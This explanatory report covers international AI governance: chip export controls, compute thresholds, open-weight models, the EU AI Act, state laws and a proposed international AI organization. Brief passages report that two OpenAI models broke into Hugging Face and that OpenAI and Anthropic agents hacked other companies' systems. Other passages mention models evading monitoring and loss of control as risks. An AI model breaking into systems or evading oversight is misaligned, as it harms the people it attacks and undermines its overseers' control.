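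The same rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A company that moved its headquarters out of the United States would lose that exemption, which would make chips harder to get in those countries too.

People can also leave without the company. Mistral, a French developer, has hired many former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, and the US government has not objected. Within a few years, the location of today's chips will matter much less than where companies install new ones, so a developer could move abroad gradually by building each new data center there. Redwood expects the government to resist that too, but there would be no single moment at which to act.

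The argument is convincing for a company that leaves suddenly, but less so for one that leaves gradually. It also assumes that the government cares more about keeping its hold on the company than about pleasing it. A developer may get a safety rule weakened by telling Washington that the rule will help China catch up, without mentioning relocation.

### Chips as a chokepoint

Chips are the part of the AI business that governments can most easily find. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Google designs its own chips with Broadcom. Epoch AI estimated that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025.

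The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and has since extended the controls several times. They also apply outside the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan with American software or equipment can need an American license. China makes its own chips, but not enough of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

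For years the controls covered where a chip went and largely ignored who used it. A Chinese developer that could not buy Nvidia chips could legally rent them in a third country and train a model over the internet. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that American officials were mapping this trade by August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced the response in November, saying that remote computing in third countries must not become a way around the restrictions.

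The new rule took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance, or about 760 H100s. This is strict, because at 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations, a modest training run by current standards. Linked data centers count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among them. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

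Much depends on what "knows" means, because a developer can rent computing power through a company that hides its ownership, as the owners of shadow tankers do. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects that data center operators will have to check their customers much more closely.

Smugglers also physically move chips into China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork moved Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the trade in the billions. Procurement records show that the buyers include blacklisted Chinese universities, which the controls specifically target (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*). American officials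 have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

Nobody has a reliable total for the chips that reach China despite export controls. But a few billion dollars' worth is small compared with what the largest American companies install, so the controls probably still hold China back.

American chip controls show that a government can withhold something AI developers badly need, but they aren't designed to spread a safety rule. When the FAA downgrades a country, the country can recover its rating by improving its oversight. The chip controls give China no such option, because their purpose is to limit what China can build, however carefully it builds it. Nobody has yet tried to supply chips in return for good safety practice.

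### Thresholds that models slip under

Before a model exists to be tested, a regulator can ask how much computing a company plans to use to train it. Governments therefore wrote rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26, as does California's law on frontier models, and the EU AI Act uses 10^25 for its stricter duties. This number worked fairly well as a proxy for danger for a while, because the most capable models were usually those trained with the most computing.

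In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) said that some of these models had advanced the frontier. A law whose only test was a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss them.

Better training methods account for much of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that these methods make training about six times as efficient every year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and less than 10^25 after about 15 months.

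Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Extra computing sometimes adds little ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Companies also spend heavily on experiments to find better training methods, and a threshold for a single training run does not count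 those experiments.

Low thresholds are also harder to police. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 32,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months. Those chips represent 0.2 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates the world had at the end of 2025, and the total is growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, enough for about 60 such runs at once.

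In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on watching large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the biggest models to have used more than 10^26 operations. If a dangerous capability first took 3 × 10^26 operations and better methods have since made training three times as efficient, it still takes 10^26. Nesov's point is fair for today's strongest models, but it should reassure a regulator for only a year or two.

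Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). By the sixfold estimate, lowering the threshold by a factor of ten would gain about 15 months. Lowering it repeatedly would eventually bring in university laboratories and small companies whose models pose no special risk.

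McCandlish and Kaplan both want regulators to look at what models can do as well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan thinks a limit on this alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own. Anthropic would combine tests of a finished model's abilities and of whether it can evade monitoring with measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. It would also give outside evaluators access to the laboratories. These measures make sense, but they replace a number that a company could report on a form with a judgment that somebody has to make inside the company. A foreign government could check that judgment only with the consent of the company and probably of the company's home government.

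### Once the weights are public

Everything so far assumes that a developer keeps its model's parameters private. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. A government can regulate the developer before publication. After that, it has no license to revoke, and deleting the original file doesn't affect the copies.

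The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leading open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4.

To make its model safer, Moonshot voluntarily removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous version had scored 33 percent, so the new model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Because the weights are public, someone with enough chips and skill could train it on the missing material.

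Any national rule loses its effect once foreign models catch up. If the United States forbids its companies to sell a model that can plan a certain kind of attack, and a foreign open-weight model gains the same ability eight months later, the rule has delayed access to that ability by eight months. The delay can help a great deal if banks and hospitals use it to repair their software, but otherwise it helps very little.

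Governments still have some control over the everyday use of open-weight models. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many businesses run them through cloud providers, and regulators can tell those providers which models they may offer. This restricts which models a bank or hospital uses, but it does little to stop a criminal group with its own servers.

China could do more, since Moonshot and its main competitors are located there. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not providing access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which let other companies' software use a model. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source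 releases and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. A Chinese company might therefore need permission to install a model in a data center in Brazil, but not to serve Brazilian customers from a data center in China.

The American rule from November has almost the opposite gap. It restricts remote use of chips, but model weights no longer have an export classification. Each government has controlled what it most fears losing to the other, but neither has done much to stop its developers from selling to the rest of the world.

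### Four possible outcomes

In an essay based on their article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or look for a way around the rule. The government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds this too burdensome can leave the market, as Google did in China rather than comply with censorship laws.

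Companies also play countries against one another. They can offer investment to the government with the looser rules or try to capture a regulator. According to the essay, technology companies have done this with Ireland's privacy authority, and Mistral has partly succeeded in the EU. If governments tolerate differences between their rules, companies exploit them, but if governments close off their markets, companies lose the savings from building one product for everyone.

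| Outcome | What governments do | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Regulate at home and put up with some evasion | Work across borders and adapt where they must |
| International harmonization | Settle differences through treaties, mutual recognition or joint rules | Support common rules to save on compliance |
| Unilateral imposition | One large market adopts a strict rule early | Follow it everywhere, as Apple did with the EU's rule on phone chargers |
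| Global fragmentation | Insist on their own systems whatever the cost | Build separate products or give up some markets |

Lancieri and colleagues consider global harmonization and a Brussels effect unlikely in the near future. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate within groups of allies where it benefits them. Their main evidence is President Trump's order of January 2025, which withdrew several of the Biden administration's safety measures.

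The game allows all four outcomes, so this forecast rests on their reading of politics in 2025. It has held up fairly well for chips, where American controls and China's efforts to replace Nvidia both point toward separate systems. Models have been harder to restrict. An American company can download a Chinese model in an afternoon, and neither government's new rules would prevent that.

### Has any AI work moved?

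United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to places with fewer rules, but it names none that has done so. Redwood says that AI companies have used the threat of relocation to fight regulation, which is evidence of lobbying rather than relocation. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld some of their newest models in Europe, saying that the law there was unclear. In those cases the companies limited Europeans' access to their products without relocating.

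There is so far no documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape a safety rule. The clearest example of AI work moving across borders is Chinese developers renting chips in other countries. It shows that a company can train a model far from home when it has a strong enough reason, but these developers' reason was an American ban on selling them chips. The companies that left Delaware were changing which state's law governs their shareholders.

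That may be because companies have had little to escape. Few governments have imposed costly AI safety rules, and, as with moving a factory, a small saving can't justify leaving behind a power supply and billions of dollars' worth of chips. Stricter rules could change this, particularly for a company already choosing a site for its next data center.

Moving AI training abroad would also be hard to detect. Economists used customs records of battery shipments and census counts of recycling plants to show that battery recycling had moved to Mexico. AI developers usually keep the details of their training runs secret, and a company that moved a run to a data center abroad would have no general duty to tell the public why.

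## Whether EU and US state AI laws bind companies elsewhere

A developer can't avoid the EU AI Act by training its models in another country, because the Act applies to companies that serve European customers. Article 2 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies whose AI systems (the applications built on such models) produce output that someone uses in the EU. A Texas company that ranks job applicants for a bank in Paris therefore comes under the Act even if its software runs only in Texas.

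The European Commission interprets "placing a model on the market" broadly. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Freshfields, offering a model through an app, a cloud service or a public download site can count, even if the model is free. A Chinese developer would therefore be unlikely to avoid the Act by publishing its weights instead of selling access.

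### Duties on the strongest models

Developers of all general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Act presumes that a model has *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under *Article 55* of the Act, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks.

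The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. For example, the Act lets a company evaluate its own model, but the code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified experts. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the first signatories, and no major Chinese developer has joined since.

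Meta and the Chinese developers must still obey the Act, but they have to prove compliance another way. They also lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

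The EU AI Act's duties on models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

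On August 24 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which also describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. That summer, for example, two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

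### Why the high-risk rules are late

The Act also sets duties for *high-risk* uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications, scoring credit and assisting in surgery among these uses. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but that June the EU amended the Act to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. From December 2, 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent.

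One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). National governments were also late. They were supposed to tell the Commission by August 2025 which office would act as their contact point, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026.

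The other reason was competition. EU leaders had been calling for lighter regulation since 2024, after reports on Europe's economy by two former Italian prime ministers, Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. The Council, which represents the member governments, presented the delay as a step toward a more competitive Europe. The desire to be more competitive also drives races to the bottom, but the missing standards would have been a good reason to wait even if Europe had no rivals. Raposo, a critic of the Act's burdens, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. If she is right, they will postpone companies' compliance costs but not reduce them much.

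### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, S.B. 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Like the EU, both states make developers assess the risks of their strongest models, take steps to reduce those risks and publish a safety framework describing how they do this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds larger differences in what the rules cover.

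| | EU Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^25 operations, or designated by the AI Office | Over 10^26 operations, if the developer's revenue is at least $500 million | Same as California |
| Risks covered | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, violations of rights | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Same as California |
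| Outside evaluation | Required by the code, with exceptions | Developer must disclose whether it used any | Same as California |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models exceeded 10^26 operations and about 15 more exceeded 10^25. By that count, the EU's strictest duties could apply to about six times as many models as the state laws.

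California can regulate OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as their home government because all four have their headquarters there. A test they run in California also protects users in other countries, such as Brazil. California's law is much less useful for regulating a foreign developer that has a strong model but less than $500 million in revenue.

California and New York passed modest laws after stricter proposals had failed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on the data centers that rented them computing power. Legislators later removed mandatory outside evaluation from both S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with the RAISE Act's ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk. Illinois is a partial exception, since it recently approved a law that requires outside evaluation.

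The requirements that survived were close to what the leading developers already did, or said they did. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023. The new laws probably add little beyond paperwork and the risk of a penalty for a company that keeps its own promises, but they could be a greater burden on one that doesn't. CSIS cites a tracker of the safety commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, which gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

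American and European governments have mostly agreed on measures that the industry had already accepted, so the similarity between their rules is weak evidence that governments can harmonize an expensive AI rule. Even these measures may not last in the United States, where a draft federal bill would block state laws on AI development for three years. The Trump administration's agreement with AI companies lets them supervise themselves, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

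### A forecast from 2022

While the AI Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the Act would change both companies' conduct and governments' laws outside Europe. They thought the effect on conduct was especially likely at large American technology companies with high-risk systems.

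Nobody can test that last prediction yet, because the high-risk duties won't begin until December 2027. The prediction about laws has some support. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending, much as the EU does with high-risk ones. But CSIS doubts that Europe was the model for the American states. President Biden's 2023 order on AI came before the final AI Act, and EU negotiators used the order's computing threshold as a benchmark for their own. Some people were also involved in both American and EU efforts, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supported S.B. 1047 and then led a group that helped write the EU code.

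Companies' conduct so far gives the forecast less support, since they have often treated Europe separately:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information.
- Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later. It blamed the EU's competition law for large digital platforms.
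- Meta's license for its Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images, released in September 2024, excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. Europeans could still use products that others built with those models.
- Meta's chatbot reached the EU in March 2025 in a text-only version, without the image tools available to Americans.

All of these happened before the AI Act's duties on models took effect, and the companies were mostly worried about privacy or competition law. They show how easily a company can separate its European customers from its other customers, but not how it will respond to the Act.

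Some policies have also applied worldwide, but EU law did not produce the clearest cases. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected organizations worldwide because the model was so good at finding security flaws. No government could have forced it to. In June, the US government ordered that people who weren't American citizens lose access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), Fable 5 then briefly went offline worldwide, presumably because Anthropic couldn't quickly check every user's citizenship. The government later withdrew the order.

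### Training once, deploying many times

A rule about training is harder to confine to Europe than a rule about how a company offers the finished model. Suppose a developer spends $500 million training a model, and an EU training rule adds $10 million. Training a second model for everyone else would cost another $500 million, so the developer will follow the rule for the single model it sells everywhere. (It would leave Europe only if it earned less than $10 million there.)

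Now suppose the EU requires a warning that reduces sales by 1 percent wherever it is shown. If the developer sells $1 billion worth in the EU and $4 billion worth elsewhere, showing everyone the warning costs $50 million a year, and showing it only to Europeans costs $10 million. Software that recognizes European users costs far less than the $40 million difference, so the developer won't show the warning to the rest of the world. Bradford's condition that production must be indivisible holds for the training rule but not for the warning.

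Some of the AI Act's duties apply during training. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its first large training run, and the developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends. If an evaluation leads the developer to remove a dangerous ability from the model itself, users everywhere are safer, but a developer that adds a filter instead can turn it on only for Europeans.

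The developer can also release the model elsewhere first. Article 2 excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so the EU's influence over training depends on whether the developer wants to sell that model in Europe.

### Ways around the Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways companies could follow the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. Companies have a reason to try, since some estimates put the cost of compliance at up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or as much as 17 percent of development costs. The paper found little documented avoidance, but most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect.

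A developer might first try to stay off the EU market by clearly forbidding customers to use its model there. If an American software company sells a product built on the model in the EU anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties, though it may know far less about how the model works. A developer could also keep its strongest model for its own staff. Internal use counts as placing the model on the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using a model to design its successor might not count, although such a model could be more dangerous than anything the company sells.

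Open-source releases are exempt from some duties under the Act if the developer publishes the weights under a free license and doesn't charge for the model. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October 2026, would probably not qualify if it is as strong as Meta says. At the time of the release, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that publishing the weights would decide which duties Meta had under the Act, but that is true only if the model poses no systemic risk.

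Companies have more room to avoid obligations through how their models are classified. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. It could use 2 × 10^25 operations to improve a model that took 9 × 10^25 to train and stay below that limit, although a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would count as a systemic risk. A developer can also report a lower computing figure, or argue that its model is less capable than models trained with that much computation usually are. The AI Office can demand the records behind the figure, but a foreign developer keeps them on its own computers outside the EU.

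## Agreements on AI safety between rival states

The United States and China would probably each want something in return for letting the EU's AI Office check a developer's records in California or Beijing. An international agreement could settle such terms in advance, but the two countries it would need most are rivals.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. Its members would agree on minimum standards for regulating the most capable models, and the IAIO would judge whether each government had adopted and was enforcing them. National regulators would still oversee the companies and their models.

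Two trade rules would make a certificate valuable. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country specialized chips and other things AI developers need.

Banning imports hurts a country's own buyers, so each member might prefer to leave enforcement to the others. The proposal therefore makes the trade bans part of the standard, so that a member that kept trading with uncertified countries could lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem, because governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. But the IAIO would have to be willing to decertify a member for breaking the ban. If Germany kept buying from an uncertified China, the other members would have to ban trade with Germany too or accept that members could ignore the ban.

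*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could start the IAIO and let the trade rules draw in the rest. Poorer countries could join cheaply if the IAIO monitored companies on their behalf. The full proposal called for governments to agree on the organization's structure within six months of a global summit, but three years later the organization does not exist.

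The IAIO would have no authority over military and intelligence systems. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies, and thought that talks on military AI would be slower and harder. But they define military AI in two ways. Under one definition, AI is military only if it is built under the state's direct authority, so a commercial model would stay under the rules even if an army bought it. Under the other, AI is military if it is put to military use, so the army's copy would be exempt. The difference matters now that OpenAI has announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon.

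### Where the copy of ICAO may fail

The FAA and the EU each decide for themselves whether to restrict a country's airlines if it supervises them badly, whereas the IAIO would oblige every member to exclude countries that failed to meet its standards. Trager and colleagues also modeled the IAIO on the International Maritime Organization and FATF. These two precedents are less encouraging, since hundreds of ships sail under false flags and most countries' crypto rules fall well short of FATF's standard.

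They chose these models over the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. Countries with leading AI laboratories would worry about foreign inspectors learning their secrets, and a national regulator could respond faster to a violation.

The import ban is the weakest part of the copy. An airline can't hide its nationality from the airport where it wants to land, but goods carry no sign of the AI that helped make them. If a washing machine arrives in Rotterdam, one engineer may have used an uncertified model to design its pump, another may have used it to write the control software, and the company that supplied the rubber seals may have used it to answer email. The manufacturer may not know. If it has 50 suppliers, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of having used an uncertified model, the chance that at least one did is 92 percent.

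The EU's carbon border charge can use default figures when actual ones are missing, but it is hard to imagine a default figure for the uncertified AI in a washing machine. Open-weight models add a further difficulty, because a company in a certified country can download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines. Someone would then have to decide whether the company's products contained Chinese AI.

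Banning the AI services themselves would be much easier. Governments could tell cloud providers, app stores and banks not to deal with uncertified developers, much as India had offshore crypto exchanges removed from its app stores. But a country that sells few AI services abroad would lose little from such a ban, so it would feel less pressure to join than the threat to its ordinary exports was meant to create.

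The other weakness is that excluding a large country would also hurt the members. The EU could ban all of Indonesia's airlines with little harm to itself. But many Chinese factories presumably use Chinese AI, so a full ban on an uncertified China would cover a large part of what the world buys from it, and China would surely retaliate. Excluding the United States would cut members off from most of the strongest models.

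Withholding chips would not add much pressure on China, because the United States already restricts their sale. Letting China buy chips once it is certified, as a reward for good safety practice, might do more, but the United States would have to give up an advantage it has spent four years protecting. A threat to withhold chips from the United States would depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands, and neither seems likely to make it.

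The IAIO would therefore have the most power over middle-sized trading countries, which are not where companies train the most dangerous models. It could still be useful there, because a developer that wanted to escape American or Chinese rules would have fewer places to go.

### The case that rivals won't agree

When safety requirements delay an airliner, its manufacturer loses sales. If a lead in AI gives a country better tools for hacking, intelligence or war planning, then delaying a model for safety also means losing some military strength. Few governments will accept that loss without a way to verify that their rivals are following the same rules.

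*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of politicians and companies already arguing this way. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban never took effect. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

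The argument has some force even for a government that takes the dangers seriously. Suppose testing would reduce the chance of a disaster caused by a country's own model from 10 percent to 2 percent, and such a disaster would do the country 100 units of harm. Testing would then prevent 8 units of expected harm. But the delay would do 5 units of harm and losing ground to a rival would do another 6, for a total of 11, so the country doesn't test. If an agreement made both countries test, neither would lose ground. Each would accept 5 units of harm from the delay to prevent 8, and would also be safer from the other's model.

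In this example, the outcome also depends on how large each government thinks the danger is. If testing would reduce the risk from 20 percent to 4 percent, testing is worth 16, and the country should test whatever its rival does. Better evidence about the danger could therefore have some of the same effect as a treaty. Nobody can yet put reliable numbers on any of these quantities, though, and a government that wants to go faster can always choose lower estimates of the danger.

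### Does deregulation secure a lead?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation is a bad way to reach it. He calls the opposing view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than oversight could. He thinks this belief rests on three false assumptions.

A lead in AI may not last. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. A country that gives up its safety rules to get ahead may therefore still face the danger long after it has lost the lead.

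That figure dates from 2025, and gaps on a test can shrink because both models are close to a perfect score. But the best Chinese open-weight models are still only months behind the strongest American ones, which fits his argument. Rapid catching up also means a country that pauses to test a model should be able to recover the lost ground. The main reason for doubt is that developers are starting to use AI to help build its successors. If that makes the leader improve faster than its pursuers, a lead of a few months could become a lasting advantage.

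Another assumption is that safety rules slow innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. This is his weakest point. The review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which he cites, supports the view that environmental rules do little harm to competitiveness, but not that they pay for themselves.

The last assumption is that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri expects deregulation to help hostile governments spread disinformation in the near term, to put biological weapons within reach of small groups later, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control. Disinformation might hurt a rival more than the country that built the model, but the other two dangers could hurt everyone, including the winner of the race.

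The best reason to think that the United States and China might reach some agreement on AI safety is that they share some of the same dangers. Neither government wants a terrorist to use its models to make a pathogen, and neither gains if it loses control of its own most powerful system. But they could still disagree about how close these dangers are. Each may also trust its own engineers to handle them and want only the other side to slow down.

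### What an inspector would have to check

Even if both governments wanted an agreement, neither would rely on one it couldn't check. Each would want to know how many advanced chips the other had, what it was using them for, what the resulting models could do, and whether it was hiding stronger models.

Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry of AI chips and their owners, with a unique ID for each chip. Governments could build a system of audited disclosure on top of it, which might work like this:

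1. Manufacturers report every advanced chip they sell, and owners report where they install it and whether they resell it.
2. Each large data center reports how much computing it did, for which customers, and how much of it went into training.
3. Auditors count the chips and compare the reports with the center's capacity and electricity use.
4. The operator has to explain any computing that the reports don't cover.
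5. Evaluators test the models that came out of the largest training runs.

The third step has to be very accurate. A data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If auditors can account for 90 percent of that, the missing tenth is still about three times the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Electricity bills won't show what the missing tenth was used for, since chips use a great deal of power whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. The auditors would need the center's own records of each job, which the operator could alter.

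An aircraft inspector can see whether a jet has the nitrogen system. A drug inspector depends on records, as an AI auditor would, but the records of a clinical trial are usually spread across many hospitals. The inspector can compare the company's data with a hospital's charts, and a large fraud would need the help of doctors and nurses at many hospitals. A single AI company, however, may hold all the records of a training run, and both the company and its government may want to keep the run secret.

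Testing the finished model has its own problems. Anthropic wants evaluators to check whether a model can evade monitoring, which inspectors of fuel tanks don't have to consider. A foreign inspector with full access to a model might also learn how the developer trained it, or even copy it, and these may be the secrets a country most wants to protect. Confirming that a jet has a voice recorder, by contrast, reveals nothing about how to build a better jet. Trager and colleagues warn that governments may try to use a monitoring body to obtain such secrets.

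Leaving inspections to national regulators reduces that risk, but the United States and China would then have to trust each other's regulators. Regulators around the world trusted the FAA on the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA failed them even though it had no strategic reason to hide the fault. Auditing the regulators would help only partly, because ICAO's experience suggests that auditors would find it easier to confirm that a country has an AI law than that its officials act on the problems those officials find.

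Rough checks may still be good enough for some rules. Hiding 3,000 chips is much easier than hiding a million, so a limit on only the largest training runs would be easier to verify than a limit that also covers smaller ones. But better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs, so such a limit would gradually stop covering the models it was written for.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

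In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

The channel could be useful if an AI agent caused an international incident. That year OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If an American agent did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent a crisis. However, the channel does not make either country test its models more carefully.

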